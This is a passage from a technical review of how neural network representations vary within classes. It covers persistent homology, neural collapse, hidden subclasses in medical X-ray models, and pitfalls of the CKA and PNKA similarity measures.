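| Simulate classes that range gradually from one cloud to several clumps | The classes fall into two groups with a gap between them |
| Score test images that played no part in the fit | The gap between the groups shrinks or disappears |
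| Keep 16 directions in stages 3 and 4, and 64 in stages 1 and 2 | The groups follow the number of directions, not the stage |
| Run the sampler for longer, from several starting assignments | Some classes change group |

The last check matters because the 2020 study ran its sampler for 2,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000. Jamroż and Kurdziel used a version designed to converge faster, so their 400 passes may have been enough.

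There is some evidence that the groups are not an artefact. They appeared on two datasets and in two ResNets but not in the plain network, so the fitting does not produce them from every set of representations. It would help to know whether the same classes were in the high-density group in both ResNets. If so, random variation in the sampler would be a poor explanation, but a consistent bias in the model could still explain the groups.

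This kind of bias has misled researchers before. Estimates of the dimension of a network's representations often rise over the early layers and then fall. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) cites a proof that, by two standard definitions, the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if each layer can stretch distances only up to a fixed factor. The estimates are calculated from distances between neighbouring points, and this method can make them rise even when the true dimension does not.

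### Gaps, loops and persistent homology

Świder used persistent homology, which describes the shape of a set of points without fitting a density. We join every two points within a distance $r$ of each other and fill in any triangle whose corners are all joined. As $r$ increases, separate pieces, loops and cavities appear and disappear. For each of these features, we record the value of $r$ at which it appears (its birth) and the value at which it disappears (its death).

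For example, eight points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 start as eight separate pieces. When $r$ reaches 0.77, each point joins its two neighbours, so the pieces merge into one and a loop appears. The loop lasts until $r$ reaches 1.85, when some of the triangles become large enough to cover the centre. A persistence diagram plots this loop as a point with a birth of 0.77 and a death of 1.85. Randomly scattered points form loops too, but most of them soon disappear.

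If a class consists of clumps, the separate pieces are the features to look at. Points in the same clump join at small $r$, while the clumps stay apart until $r$ is much larger.

Świder compared diagrams using the bottleneck distance. This pairs the features of two diagrams so that the largest mismatch is as small as possible, and that mismatch is the distance. A feature can also be left unpaired, which usually counts as a mismatch of half its lifetime. If we add a ninth point at the centre of the circle, the loop disappears at 1 instead of 1.85, because the centre joins all the other points at that distance. Pairing the old loop with the new one gives a mismatch of 0.85, but leaving both unpaired gives a bottleneck distance of only 0.54, half the lifetime of the longer-lived loop.

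A single added point can change the distance substantially, although small movements of the points change it only slightly. The distance also doesn't measure how many features differ. A diagram with one extra loop and a diagram with twenty extra loops of the same size can be equally far from a diagram with none.

### Świder's search for groups of classes

Świder applied this method to the classes of CIFAR-100 in VGG19 (a plain convolutional network), ResNet18, ResNet50 and a vision transformer pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned. He rescaled each image's activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then computed a diagram for each class. He also removed outliers from each class, which made almost no difference in the convolutional networks but mattered more in the transformer, where some classes had over 50 outliers in a late block.

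He found no class with a significantly different shape and no separate groups of classes. When he plotted the classes in two dimensions by their bottleneck distances, they formed a single cluster. Training and test images also had very similar diagrams, provided he used 100 of each per class.

The results depended on the number of images. Diagrams from 100 and 500 training images of the same class differed more than diagrams from 100 training and 100 test images. In VGG19, Świder compared random subsets of each class with the full 500 images, expecting the distance to shrink steadily as the subsets grew. For loops and cavities, the distance fell slightly up to about 250 images, then levelled off. He concludes that only diagrams from equal numbers of images should be compared.

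The absence of groups is weak evidence that all classes have the same shape, because the distances barely distinguish one class from another. Świder made two diagrams for each class from separate subsets of its images. In the last layers he measured, the average distance between two diagrams of the same class was almost as large as the average over all pairs:

| Network and layer | Feature | All pairs of diagrams | Pairs from the same class |
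|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, layer 16 | Separate pieces | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| VGG19, layer 16 | Loops | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| VGG19, layer 16 | Cavities | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| ResNet18, stage 4 | Separate pieces | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| ResNet18, stage 4 | Loops | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18, stage 4 | Cavities | 0.04 | 0.036 |

Most of the distance between two classes can come from which images are sampled. The separate pieces carry the most information about the class, but even their differences are small compared with the variation between pairs.

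The method can detect larger differences, such as those between networks. Świder compared three versions of ResNet50: one with random weights, one trained on ImageNet, and one trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. In the early layers, the diagrams from the two trained versions clustered together, apart from those of the random network. In deeper layers, these two gradually separated from each other. This does not show that the method could detect two groups of classes within one network.

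### Why might the two studies disagree?

The studies differ in how they prepared the representations as well as in what they measured:

| | Jamroż and Kurdziel | Świder |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 16 or 64 directions | No reduction described |
| Scaling | None described for single images | Each image rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Outliers | Kept | Removed |
| Images per class | About 500 | 100 or 500 |
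| Comparison | Log density and relative entropy | Bottleneck distance |

The rescaling would merge two clumps that differ only in the overall size of their activations, because it makes vectors such as (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) identical. Removing outliers could also delete a very small clump, although removing them changed little in the convolutional networks.

The number of dimensions may matter more. Suppose a class consists of two Gaussian clumps whose means are 8 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They hardly overlap, so a density model that fits them well will separate them. In 64 dimensions, the typical distance between two images is 11.3 within a clump and 13.9 across clumps. In 2,048 dimensions, the typical distances are 64.0 and 64.5, and the gap would be hard to find with persistent homology. Real layers do not spread equally in every direction, so this example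 exaggerates the problem, but it shows that reducing the number of dimensions can reveal clumps that distances in the full space obscure.

The studies may also not conflict. If the high-density classes are single narrow bands, as in the example with a correlation of 0.98, there are no gaps for persistent homology to find. There would also be no difference in shape to find if the two groups are an artefact of the fitting. None of these explanations has a published test. A direct test would compute persistence diagrams for the low- and high-density classes of one of the original ResNets, with and without reducing the dimensions. Jamroż and Kurdziel released their code and density estimates, which would make this easier.

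Other topological studies mostly address how representations change from layer to layer. Świder discusses two of them. *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) found that simple fully connected networks steadily simplify the topology of their data. Świder did not see this consistently in the transformer, and he did not see it in the ResNets, where the number of loops and cavities rose sharply in stage 4. That increase is an average over classes, so it doesn't show that some classes changed more than others. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations* (Purvine and colleagues, 2023) found that the same layer in two independently trained networks was more alike in shape than different layers of one network, and that classes separate in the last layers. Classes can separate in this way whether each one is a single cloud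 or several clumps.

Clumps within classes, if they exist, are probably not unique to residual networks, since *Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) recovered subclasses by clustering in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

No published study appears to have replicated the two groups. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) found that the importance of geometry varies from class to class, but it did not test whether classes divide into two kinds. Measures of a class's shape strongly predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar data for some classes and less strongly for others, especially those that stayed easy to classify when the data changed.

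## What does a class average hide, and how can it be recovered?

Suppose a unit's activations for class A form two equal groups, centered at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. For class B, the same unit's activations follow a single bell curve with a standard deviation of about 3. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 9.01, so comparing their means and variances doesn't reveal the difference.

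The mean is a fair description of B, since about a quarter of B's members lie within 1 of it, but no member of A lies that close. An input at 0 would still get the highest possible Mahalanobis score for A, even though nothing in A resembles it.

The difference between A and B is visible in single inputs. If each class has 100 members, the member of B nearest to 0 is typically about 0.04 away, while the nearest member of A is about 2.75 away. The difference also shows up in a density model. The members of A have an average log density of 0.19 under a mixture of two Gaussians, compared with −2.52 under a single Gaussian. For B, adding the second Gaussian does not increase the average log density.

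### Groups that survive neural collapse

In neural collapse, the last-layer representations of each class gather at the class mean, which could erase such groups. To test this, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five. They paired classes by their order in the dataset rather than by similarity: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it made no training errors and the usual measures showed collapse.

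To recover the original classes, they used only the representations and the knowledge that each merged class had two parts:

1. Take the last-layer representations of the training images in one merged class and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours close together.
2. Split them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres and moves the centres until the assignments settle.
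3. After doing this for all five merged classes, train a linear classifier on the full representations with the ten groups as labels, and test it on the original ten-class test set.

The accuracy was above 93%, close to that of a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Clustering doesn't show which class each group corresponds to, so Yang and colleagues tried every way of matching groups to classes and reported the best. Choosing the best match can't explain the high accuracy, because splitting each merged class in half at random would score only about 50%.

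The groups can survive collapse because clustering depends on the ratios between distances within a class, and these ratios can stay the same as the distances shrink. If the groups in class A moved to −0.003 and +0.003 and their standard deviation shrank to 0.0001, the variance would fall by a factor of a million, but the groups would still be 60 standard deviations apart. In the ResNet-18, the original classes remained visible even after 1,000 passes through the data.

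Yang and colleagues also tracked the average squared distances between the original classes during training. Images from the same original class moved closer together first, and the two original classes in each merged class moved closer together later. At the end of training, an image was still closer on average to its own original class than to the class merged with it.

A contrasting test randomly split each of the ten classes in two, giving 20 labels. Only the labels distinguish the two halves of a class. The representations first formed ten groups that matched the original classes. The 20 labels had a strong effect later, but the two halves of each class were still closer to each other than to other classes. In both tests, image content affected the last layer earlier than the labels did, and its effect persisted.

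The merged classes in the first test were easy to separate because they had little in common. The results were less clear with the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, though both stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs mixed with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the subclasses separated much better. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* reports the same contrast on larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet. Real labels usually group similar things, so clustering will probably recover less from them than the 93% suggests.

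Yang and colleagues found the effect in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG, and it was stronger with some learning rates and weight-decay settings than with others. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* found subclass structure near the end of a VGG-16, so the effect's absence in VGG on CIFAR-10 may come from the training setup as much as from the architecture.

Yang and colleagues prove that groups with the same label can stay apart in a small network with one hidden layer trained on four Gaussian clusters that share two labels. The proof requires the number of input dimensions to be much larger than the cube of the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that would mean more than $10^{14}$ dimensions, but each image has only 3,072. The proof also assumes the second layer's weights are fixed and covers a limited number of training steps.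 It therefore shows that the effect is possible, but does not explain why it occurs in a ResNet.

### Do separated groups go with better generalisation?

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021), in *Intraclass clustering*, propose that networks generalise better when they separate groups within a class, although nothing in the training objective asks for this. They test the idea with four measures. Two use the subclass labels of CIFAR-100 after training a network on the 20 superclasses. The first measures how well single units distinguish a subclass from the rest of its superclass. The second is the silhouette score, which for one input is

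$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the input's average distance to its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. It approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart. The two groups in class A have an average score of about 0.98.

The other two measures do not need subclass labels. The simpler one divides a unit's standard deviation within one class by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. For each class, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer averaged the 30 highest ratios among the network's units, then averaged the results over the classes.

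The researchers trained more than 500 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, depths, widths and other settings. Most fitted nearly all their training images, so their test accuracies differed mainly because some generalised better than others. The researchers ranked the networks by each measure and by test performance, then compared the rankings with a Kendall coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They computed the coefficient separately for each setting and averaged the results.

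The four measures had average coefficients between 0.70 and 0.84. Sharpness measures, which describe how much small changes in a network's weights affect its training loss, had coefficients between 0.33 and 0.68. For the VGG networks, the best sharpness measure (0.68) came close to the weaker of the two variance measures (0.70). In those networks, the simpler variance measure had a coefficient of 0.78 even when computed from only one unit per class.

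A correlation doesn't show that separating groups causes better generalisation, because a setting such as data augmentation could improve both independently. The simpler variance measure is also weak evidence about groups, because it would give classes A and B the same score. The two measures that use subclass labels are better evidence about groups, and their correlation coefficients were 0.71 and 0.70.

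All four measures tended to rise with depth, but the two variance measures dropped sharply in the penultimate layer, where each class becomes compact. The subclass measures did not drop there, because they compare distances within one superclass. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that groups within a class can remain distinct while the class as a whole contracts.

*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) describes a measure that requires only the network's outputs. The measure gradually blends two images from the same superclass and records how far the predicted probability of that superclass drops. A larger drop for pairs from different subclasses than for pairs from the same subclass suggests that the network has learned the subclasses as separate groups.

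### Hidden stratification

A class can have good average accuracy while the network fails on one of its subclasses. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call the presence of such unrecognised subclasses hidden stratification, and found it in three sets of X-rays:

| Task | Measure | Whole class | An easy subclass | A hard subclass |
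|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | With a chest drain: 0.94 | Without a chest drain: 0.77 |
| Abnormal bones or joints | AUC | 0.91 | With metal hardware: 0.98 | Degenerative disease: 0.76 |
| Hip fracture | Share detected | 98.1% | Moderately displaced: 100% | Subtle: 90.0% |

The chest X-rays are the most worrying case. A drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, so patients with a drain have already had medical attention. The untreated patients, for whom detection matters most, are the ones on whom the network does worst. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, and these cases dominated the class average. (If all three AUCs used the same X-rays of patients without a collapsed lung, the overall figure would be about 0.91, so the comparisons probably differed slightly.)

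A radiologist found the problem by reviewing the network's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also describe labelling subclasses in advance, as they did for the hip fractures. This gives reliable figures for the chosen subclasses but misses any that nobody thought to label.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two causes of low accuracy on a subclass. Some subclasses are difficult because they resemble another class, and knowing their labels might not help. Others are rare, so training for the best average accuracy leaves accuracy on them low. In a simple model, the paper shows that accuracy on a rare subclass can fall towards zero as the subclass gets rarer, while training to maximise accuracy on the worst subclass brings the rare subclass close to 100%.

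### Clustering representations within a class

Without subclass labels, a researcher can cluster the representations of each class and look for a group with many errors. Clustering always returns groups, so the researcher must decide how many to ask for and which ones to believe:

| Work | Number of groups | Check on the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Try 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Consider only groups of more than 100 images, then have a person inspect them |
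| Sohoni and colleagues | Choose by silhouette score, then divide further to find small groups | Filter out unsupported small groups automatically |
| *Probing clustering in neural network representations* | Known number of subclasses, multiplied by 1 to 10 | Compare with known subclass labels |
| Yang and colleagues | Two, known in advance | Compare with the original labels |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared a group of images with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the high-error group had a drain, versus 84% of the low-error group. The method failed for abnormal bones and joints, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one group and 26% of the other.

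Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small groups, which often have poor accuracy. Their method, GEORGE, therefore divides each class into more groups than the silhouette score first suggests. It then trains a second network to minimise the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Across four image tasks, this reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average. The same training with the true subclass labels reduced it by 51%, so much of the possible gain depends on finding better groups.

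The groups also helped estimate accuracy on the worst true subclass. Accuracy on the worst group was, on average, less than half as far from that value as overall accuracy was.

The silhouette score cannot by itself show that a class has groups, because it can only be computed once the class has been split into at least two. Cutting a one-dimensional bell curve such as class B in half gives an average score of about 0.55, even though there is no gap between the halves. The single-Gaussian check suggested for the density models also works here. A class with groups should score clearly higher than its artificial copy.

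Searching for the worst group can also turn up one that looks bad only by chance. Suppose a network classifies 90% of a class correctly, and we divide the class at random into 20 groups of 25. The worst group will have an accuracy of 80% or less about 87% of the time. We should therefore use one set of images to find a bad group and another to measure its accuracy.

Training a second network is another way to check the clusters. *Probing clustering in neural network representations* found that clusters from different training runs matched the known subclasses about equally well, but the runs often assigned the images to different clusters. A cluster that appears in only one run may still describe that network, but it is weak evidence that the dataset contains a distinct kind of image.

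These checks cannot help if the representations do not separate the subclass at all. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises this objection on the grounds that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, including differences in how a scanner took the image. Sohoni and colleagues give a partial answer. If two subclasses had the same distribution of representations, the network would have to be equally accurate on both, so a difference in accuracy implies some difference in the representations.

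However, that difference may not leave a gap that clustering can find. Suppose two equally common subclasses have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one centred 2 units from the decision boundary and the other 1 unit from it. The network classifies 97.7% of the first correctly and 84.1% of the second, but their combined distribution has a single peak. Sohoni and colleagues reduce this problem by also clustering along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, where such differences appear. Even along that direction, no method could reliably assign each image in this example to the right subclass.

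Researchers are still working on how to find these subclasses. Methods that improve accuracy on the worst-performing group usually assume that the groups are already known or can be approximated. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses this gap with CAPRA, a method for finding subgroups in medical images when the records needed to define them are missing.

### Clustering relevance maps

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduces Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters relevance maps, the heat maps that explain a network's output on one image. Clusters within a class can reveal that the network reaches the same label in different ways. For the "carton" class, for example, some maps might highlight the box and others a watermark. Average accuracy would not distinguish these strategies if both led to the right answer.

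Spectral clustering can estimate the number of groups. We treat each map as a node in a graph, connect similar maps, and compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. If the graph consists of three disconnected pieces, exactly three eigenvalues are zero. Real groups usually have some connections between them, so we count the eigenvalues near zero that come before a jump.

A jump doesn't guarantee that the groups represent different strategies, because maps compared pixel by pixel can differ just because the box is on the left in some photographs and on the right in others. A person still has to interpret the groups. To test an interpretation, we could add a watermark to clean photographs, or remove it from marked ones, and see whether the prediction changes.

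### Projecting a class onto its own main direction

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, reduce each representation to one number chosen to show the variation within its class. For class $k$, they find the unit vector along which its members vary most:

$$\theta_k = \arg\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert=1} \; \text{Ave}_{i \in k}\,\big[(h_i-\mu_k)\cdot\theta\big]^2$$

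They project every member onto $\theta_k$ and plot a histogram. Two peaks suggest two groups, and the images at the two ends of the histogram show what might distinguish the groups.

They applied this to the test images of Fashion-MNIST, using a ResNet50 that started from weights trained on ImageNet. The histogram for bags had two clear peaks by layer 27 of 177. Bags with a handle standing well above them were at one end, and clutches and satchels were at the other. The histogram for sandals also had two peaks in the middle layers, one for flat sandals and one for high-heeled ones, although t-SNE did not show two clear groups. The histogram for trousers had only one peak.

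The two kinds of bag were far apart on the t-SNE plots up to layer 49, connected by about layer 91, and merged by the last layers, but the final histogram still had two peaks that nearly touched. Part of the apparent merging may come from the plot, because Hoyt and Owen ran t-SNE on all ten classes together, whereas Yang and colleagues ran it on each merged class separately. Losing the distinction would not make the classifier less accurate, since both kinds have the label "bag". It classified 98.3% of bags correctly.

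Hoyt and Owen compare classes and layers by eye and inspect the extreme images, without a formal rule for the number of groups or a test for spurious peaks. They expect classes with three or more groups to need a more elaborate method. The extreme images alone cannot show that a class has more than one group, because even a class with a single peak has extremes.

The projection can also hide an obvious gap. Suppose a second unit's activation has a variance of 25 within class A and is unrelated to the class's two groups. The class then varies most along that unit, so the histogram shows one peak. Further projections at right angles to the first could still show the gap.

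### Removing the class means can remove more than the means

A researcher studying variation within classes may want to remove the differences between class means. Subtracting each class's mean from its members shifts the whole class, so the distances between its members don't change. Projecting out the class means deletes every direction in which the means differ, so it also removes any variation within classes along those directions.

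Suppose that on the unit where class A has groups at −3 and +3, class C has a mean of 10. If this is the only direction in which the class means differ, projecting it out sets every input's value on the unit to 0, which merges A's two groups. Subtracting each class's mean from its own inputs instead keeps A's groups 6 apart.

*Structure is in the zoom* (Amin, 2026) measured this kind of loss in recordings of thousands of neurons in mouse visual cortex, where the classes were eight directions of moving stripes. It compared how quickly the dimensionality of the activity grew when adding whole classes versus random subsets of the same size, then separated the contribution of the class means from that of variation within classes.

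Projecting out the seven directions spanned by the class means preserved 88% to 95% of the within-class contribution to dimensionality growth for stripes in a small part of the visual field. It preserved 56% to 79% for stripes that filled the field and 36% to 61% for stripes with low contrast. These are percentages of the contribution to dimensionality growth, not of variance. Removing seven random directions from the within-class variation reduced this contribution by at most 16% on average, so most of the larger losses came from variation along the directions spanned by the class means.

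The result comes from brains, but the same loss could occur in artificial networks, since Avidan and colleagues found substantial within-class variation along class means in their models. The data left after the projection can still carry information about the classes. In Amin's recordings, a linear classifier fell to chance (about 13%), while one that fitted a separate covariance to each class still identified the direction 21% to 67% of the time.

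## When does a score for one input mislead?

A point-wise score can depend only on an input's class, in which case it adds nothing to a class-wise analysis. It can also depend mostly on a few other inputs, or on chance differences between training runs.

### PNKA under neural collapse

Suppose that two networks have fully collapsed on the same $C$ balanced classes, so that every image lies exactly at its class mean and the means are evenly spaced. Kolling and colleagues do not derive PNKA for such networks, but it follows from the definitions. If the class means in the first network have length $L$, the inner product of images $i$ and $j$ is

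$$K(Y)_{ij} = \begin{cases} L^2 & \text{if } i \text{ and } j \text{ have the same label} \\ -L^2/(C-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All images in a class therefore have the same row. The second network has the same rows, except that its own length $M$ replaces $L$. Rescaling a row does not change its cosine with another row, so PNKA is 1 for every image. The result holds even if the labels are random, as long as both networks have collapsed on the same labels.

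Suppose the second network places one image at the mean of a different class. With many images, that image's PNKA score is the cosine between the two class means, $-1/(C-1)$, or −0.11 for ten classes. If the image instead lies on the line between the two means, its score drops below 0.85 only when it is more than about 37% of the way to the wrong one. So in collapsed networks, low scores mark images that at least one network has placed away from their class mean.

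The score barely responds to some departures from collapse. If an image's representation moves at right angles to all the class means, the only entry that changes in its row of 10,000 is its inner product with itself. Even if it moved as far from its class mean as that mean is from the global mean, the image would still score above 0.999.

Real networks are only partly collapsed, especially on test images. Kolling and colleagues also kept the version of each network with the best validation accuracy, rather than training it long after it stopped making training errors. Still, their six combinations of network and dataset have the same order by mean PNKA as by test accuracy, which is what we would expect if PNKA mostly reflected class membership. This is weak evidence, though, because there are only six averages and more accurate networks could also agree more about other things.

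For a stricter test, we could subtract each class's mean representation from those of its images in both networks, then compare each image only with others in its class. High scores would show that the networks agree about more than the class. In tightly collapsed classes, the remaining differences might be mostly noise, so this test would need several pairs of networks.

### A few inputs can determine every score

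Suppose a layer represents 10,000 images by vectors of length about 1, pointing in random directions in 100 dimensions. For 100 of the images, one extra unit has an activation of 30. A second layer has the same large activations for the same 100 images, but its other activations are independent of the first layer's. CKA between the two layers is above 0.999, although the layers are unrelated for 99% of the images. Without the 100 extreme images, CKA is about 0.01.

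PNKA has the same problem. After centring, an ordinary image lies at −0.3 on the extra unit and an extreme one at 29.7, so their inner product is about −8.9. Inner products between ordinary images are only about 0.1, so the extreme images largely determine the direction of every row. An ordinary image scores about 0.99 when the evaluation set includes the extreme images and about 0.01 when it doesn't.

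In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found inputs like these in real networks. They trained ResNets of many depths and widths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and microscope images of tissue, and computed CKA between all pairs of layers within each network. In networks that were large for their training set, long blocks of consecutive layers had very high CKA with one another. Their earlier paper, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), had linked these blocks to the first principal component, the direction in which the representations vary most. Removing that component nearly eliminated the blocks.

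Nguyen and colleagues (2022) traced the component to a small group of images, which they call dominant datapoints. These images had projections onto the component that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. When the researchers excluded the 10% most dominant images from the analysis of a 164-layer ResNet, the blocks disappeared in all three training runs. In one run, excluding 1% was enough. The high CKA was correct for the full set of images, but it was little evidence of how the layers represent most of them.

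Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small datasets, so dominant inputs may matter less in models trained on far more data. We can check for dominant inputs by recomputing a score twice, once without the 1% of inputs farthest from the mean and once without the farthest 10%.

Testing CKA on random subsets cannot replace this check. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that CKA was stable across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images each. But a random subset normally contains about the same share of dominant images as the full dataset, so CKA could be stable even if it depends on those images.

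### Changing CKA without changing the predictions

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated how far CKA can fall when part of a dataset moves. They take a set of representations centred on zero, copy it, and leave a subset $S$ of the copy in place while moving everything else a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

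$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \text{mean of } S\rVert^2}{\text{average squared length}} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs in $S$, and $D$ is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the representations effectively vary in. The subset can be a single input, since after centring, moving all the others is the same as moving that one the opposite way. For an input of typical length among 10,000, with $D = 100$, the limit is 10/9,999, or about 0.001. The other 9,999 inputs keep their positions relative to one another, but their PNKA scores also fall to near zero in this limit, because the displaced input's entry comes to dominate every row.

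Davari and colleagues tested this on a nine-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In the layer before the output, they moved a whole class in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA quickly fell to about 0, although one linear classifier could still label both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single image also lowered CKA drastically, but only when they moved it much farther.

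They then retrained the network to produce a chosen pattern of CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones:

| Target pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as dissimilar as possible | 85.4% |
| A heat map in the shape of a Christmas tree | 85.5% |

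Retraining the network to make all its layers as similar as possible moved part of one class far from the other images, although the objective didn't require this. The experiment shows that networks with very different CKA values can be equally accurate. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks, and Davari and colleagues note that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several similarity measures together.

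CKA can be low even when every input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, so comparing nearest neighbours is a useful second measure. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that two models can rank all the distances between inputs in the same order and still fail a CKA test. CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances, so stretching the long ones more than the short ones can lower it.

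### Similar inputs and untrained networks

Two photographs with similar pixels will often have similar representations in the early layers, whatever the network's weights. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, correct for this by subtracting the similarity of the inputs from the similarity of their representations:

$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K_0$$

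$K_0$ contains the inner products of the raw inputs, and $\hat\alpha$ is the number that makes the remainder $dK$ as small as possible. The method computes this remainder for both networks, removes any negative eigenvalues from the remainders, and computes CKA on the results.

They illustrate the problem with the first layer of ResNet-18 and 20 images from CIFAR-10. Two networks with randomised weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. Davari and colleagues also found relatively high CKA in the early layers when they compared a trained network with an untrained one and with one trained on random labels.

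In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with 50 others trained on CIFAR-10. They counted how many of these pairs were significantly more similar than pairs of random networks. In a preprint of the paper, Cui and colleagues did this with two kinds of random network, one made with very large random noise and one made by shuffling the trained weights within each layer:

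| Block of layers | CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, noise | CKA, shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% to 4% |

How much the correction helps depends heavily on the baseline. With noise, it raises detection from none of the pairs to all of them in two blocks, but with shuffled weights it matters in only one. We should therefore try more than one kind of random network before concluding that a score reflects training.

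The correction also had mixed results in other tests. For language models fine-tuned on four languages, it raised the rank correlation between representation similarity and data similarity from −0.23 to 0.72. It raised the correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images only from 0.139 to 0.145. Cui and colleagues expect ordinary CKA to be adequate for networks trained on the same dataset and suggest the simple subtraction may not suit deeper layers.

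We can compute point-wise scores for pairs of untrained networks as well as trained ones. If the same images score lowest in both cases, training does not explain their low scores.

To test a finding about classes, we can shuffle the labels among the images and repeat the analysis on the same representations. For example, when Kolling and colleagues removed single units, more than half of the 100 most affected images often belonged to one class. With shuffled labels, each of the ten classes would have about 10 of those images, and rarely more than 20, so the finding easily passes this test.

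### Repeated runs and held-out inputs

The dominant images that Nguyen and colleagues found depended on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. These images had blue backgrounds in one ResNet and white backgrounds in another of the same design. If we had studied only the first network, we might have concluded that ResNets respond unusually strongly to blue backgrounds. The more general finding, that some simple property of the images comes to dominate, held across seeds.

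PNKA scores also vary with the random seed. Kolling and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 0.022 on CIFAR-10, so an image that scores 0.86 with one pair of networks could easily fall below the 0.85 cutoff with another. Because they used only three pairs, the size of this variation is itself uncertain. Reporting the number of pairs in which an image scores below the cutoff would be more informative.

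Selecting extreme inputs makes the problem worse. Suppose that scores for 10,000 images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that scores from two sets of runs have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 lowest-scoring images in the first set will average about 0.79 in that set but about 0.85 in the second, because some of them scored low the first time by chance. We should choose the images with one set of runs and report their scores from another.

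Looking for a common feature among the lowest-scoring images is also risky. Suppose we inspect ten images and consider 100 unrelated properties, such as a plain background or a cropped object, each present in 10% of the dataset. Even if the ten images were chosen at random, there would be a 72% chance that at least one property appeared in four or more of them. To test such a pattern, we can choose the property first, then check whether it is also more common among the lowest-scoring images in a part of the dataset we have not inspected.

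A pattern that holds in new images still doesn't show that the property causes the scores, because properties can occur together, as blue backgrounds and airplanes often do. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether colour was the cause by filling images with the colour of a dominant image's top-left pixel. These plain images activated the network even more strongly than the originals. The network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded strongly to solid blue but not to solid white, and the other network did the opposite. Randomly altering the colours of the training images also weakened the blocks of similar layers.

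## What takes the place of classes in language models?

Ordinary text doesn't come with class labels like the ten in CIFAR-10. A language model processes text as tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). At each position, it computes a representation and uses it to predict the next token. To pool these representations, a researcher must decide which ones belong together.

The groups might share a next token, a concept such as truth, or a task. The same representation then has different neighbours under each choice. Suppose we record the representation at the last word of each of these sentences:

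| Sentence so far | Next token | Truth | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | full stop | true | naming a capital |
| The capital of France is Rome | full stop | false | naming a capital |
| The capital of Peru is Lima | comma | true | naming a capital |
| Two plus two is four | full stop | true | arithmetic |
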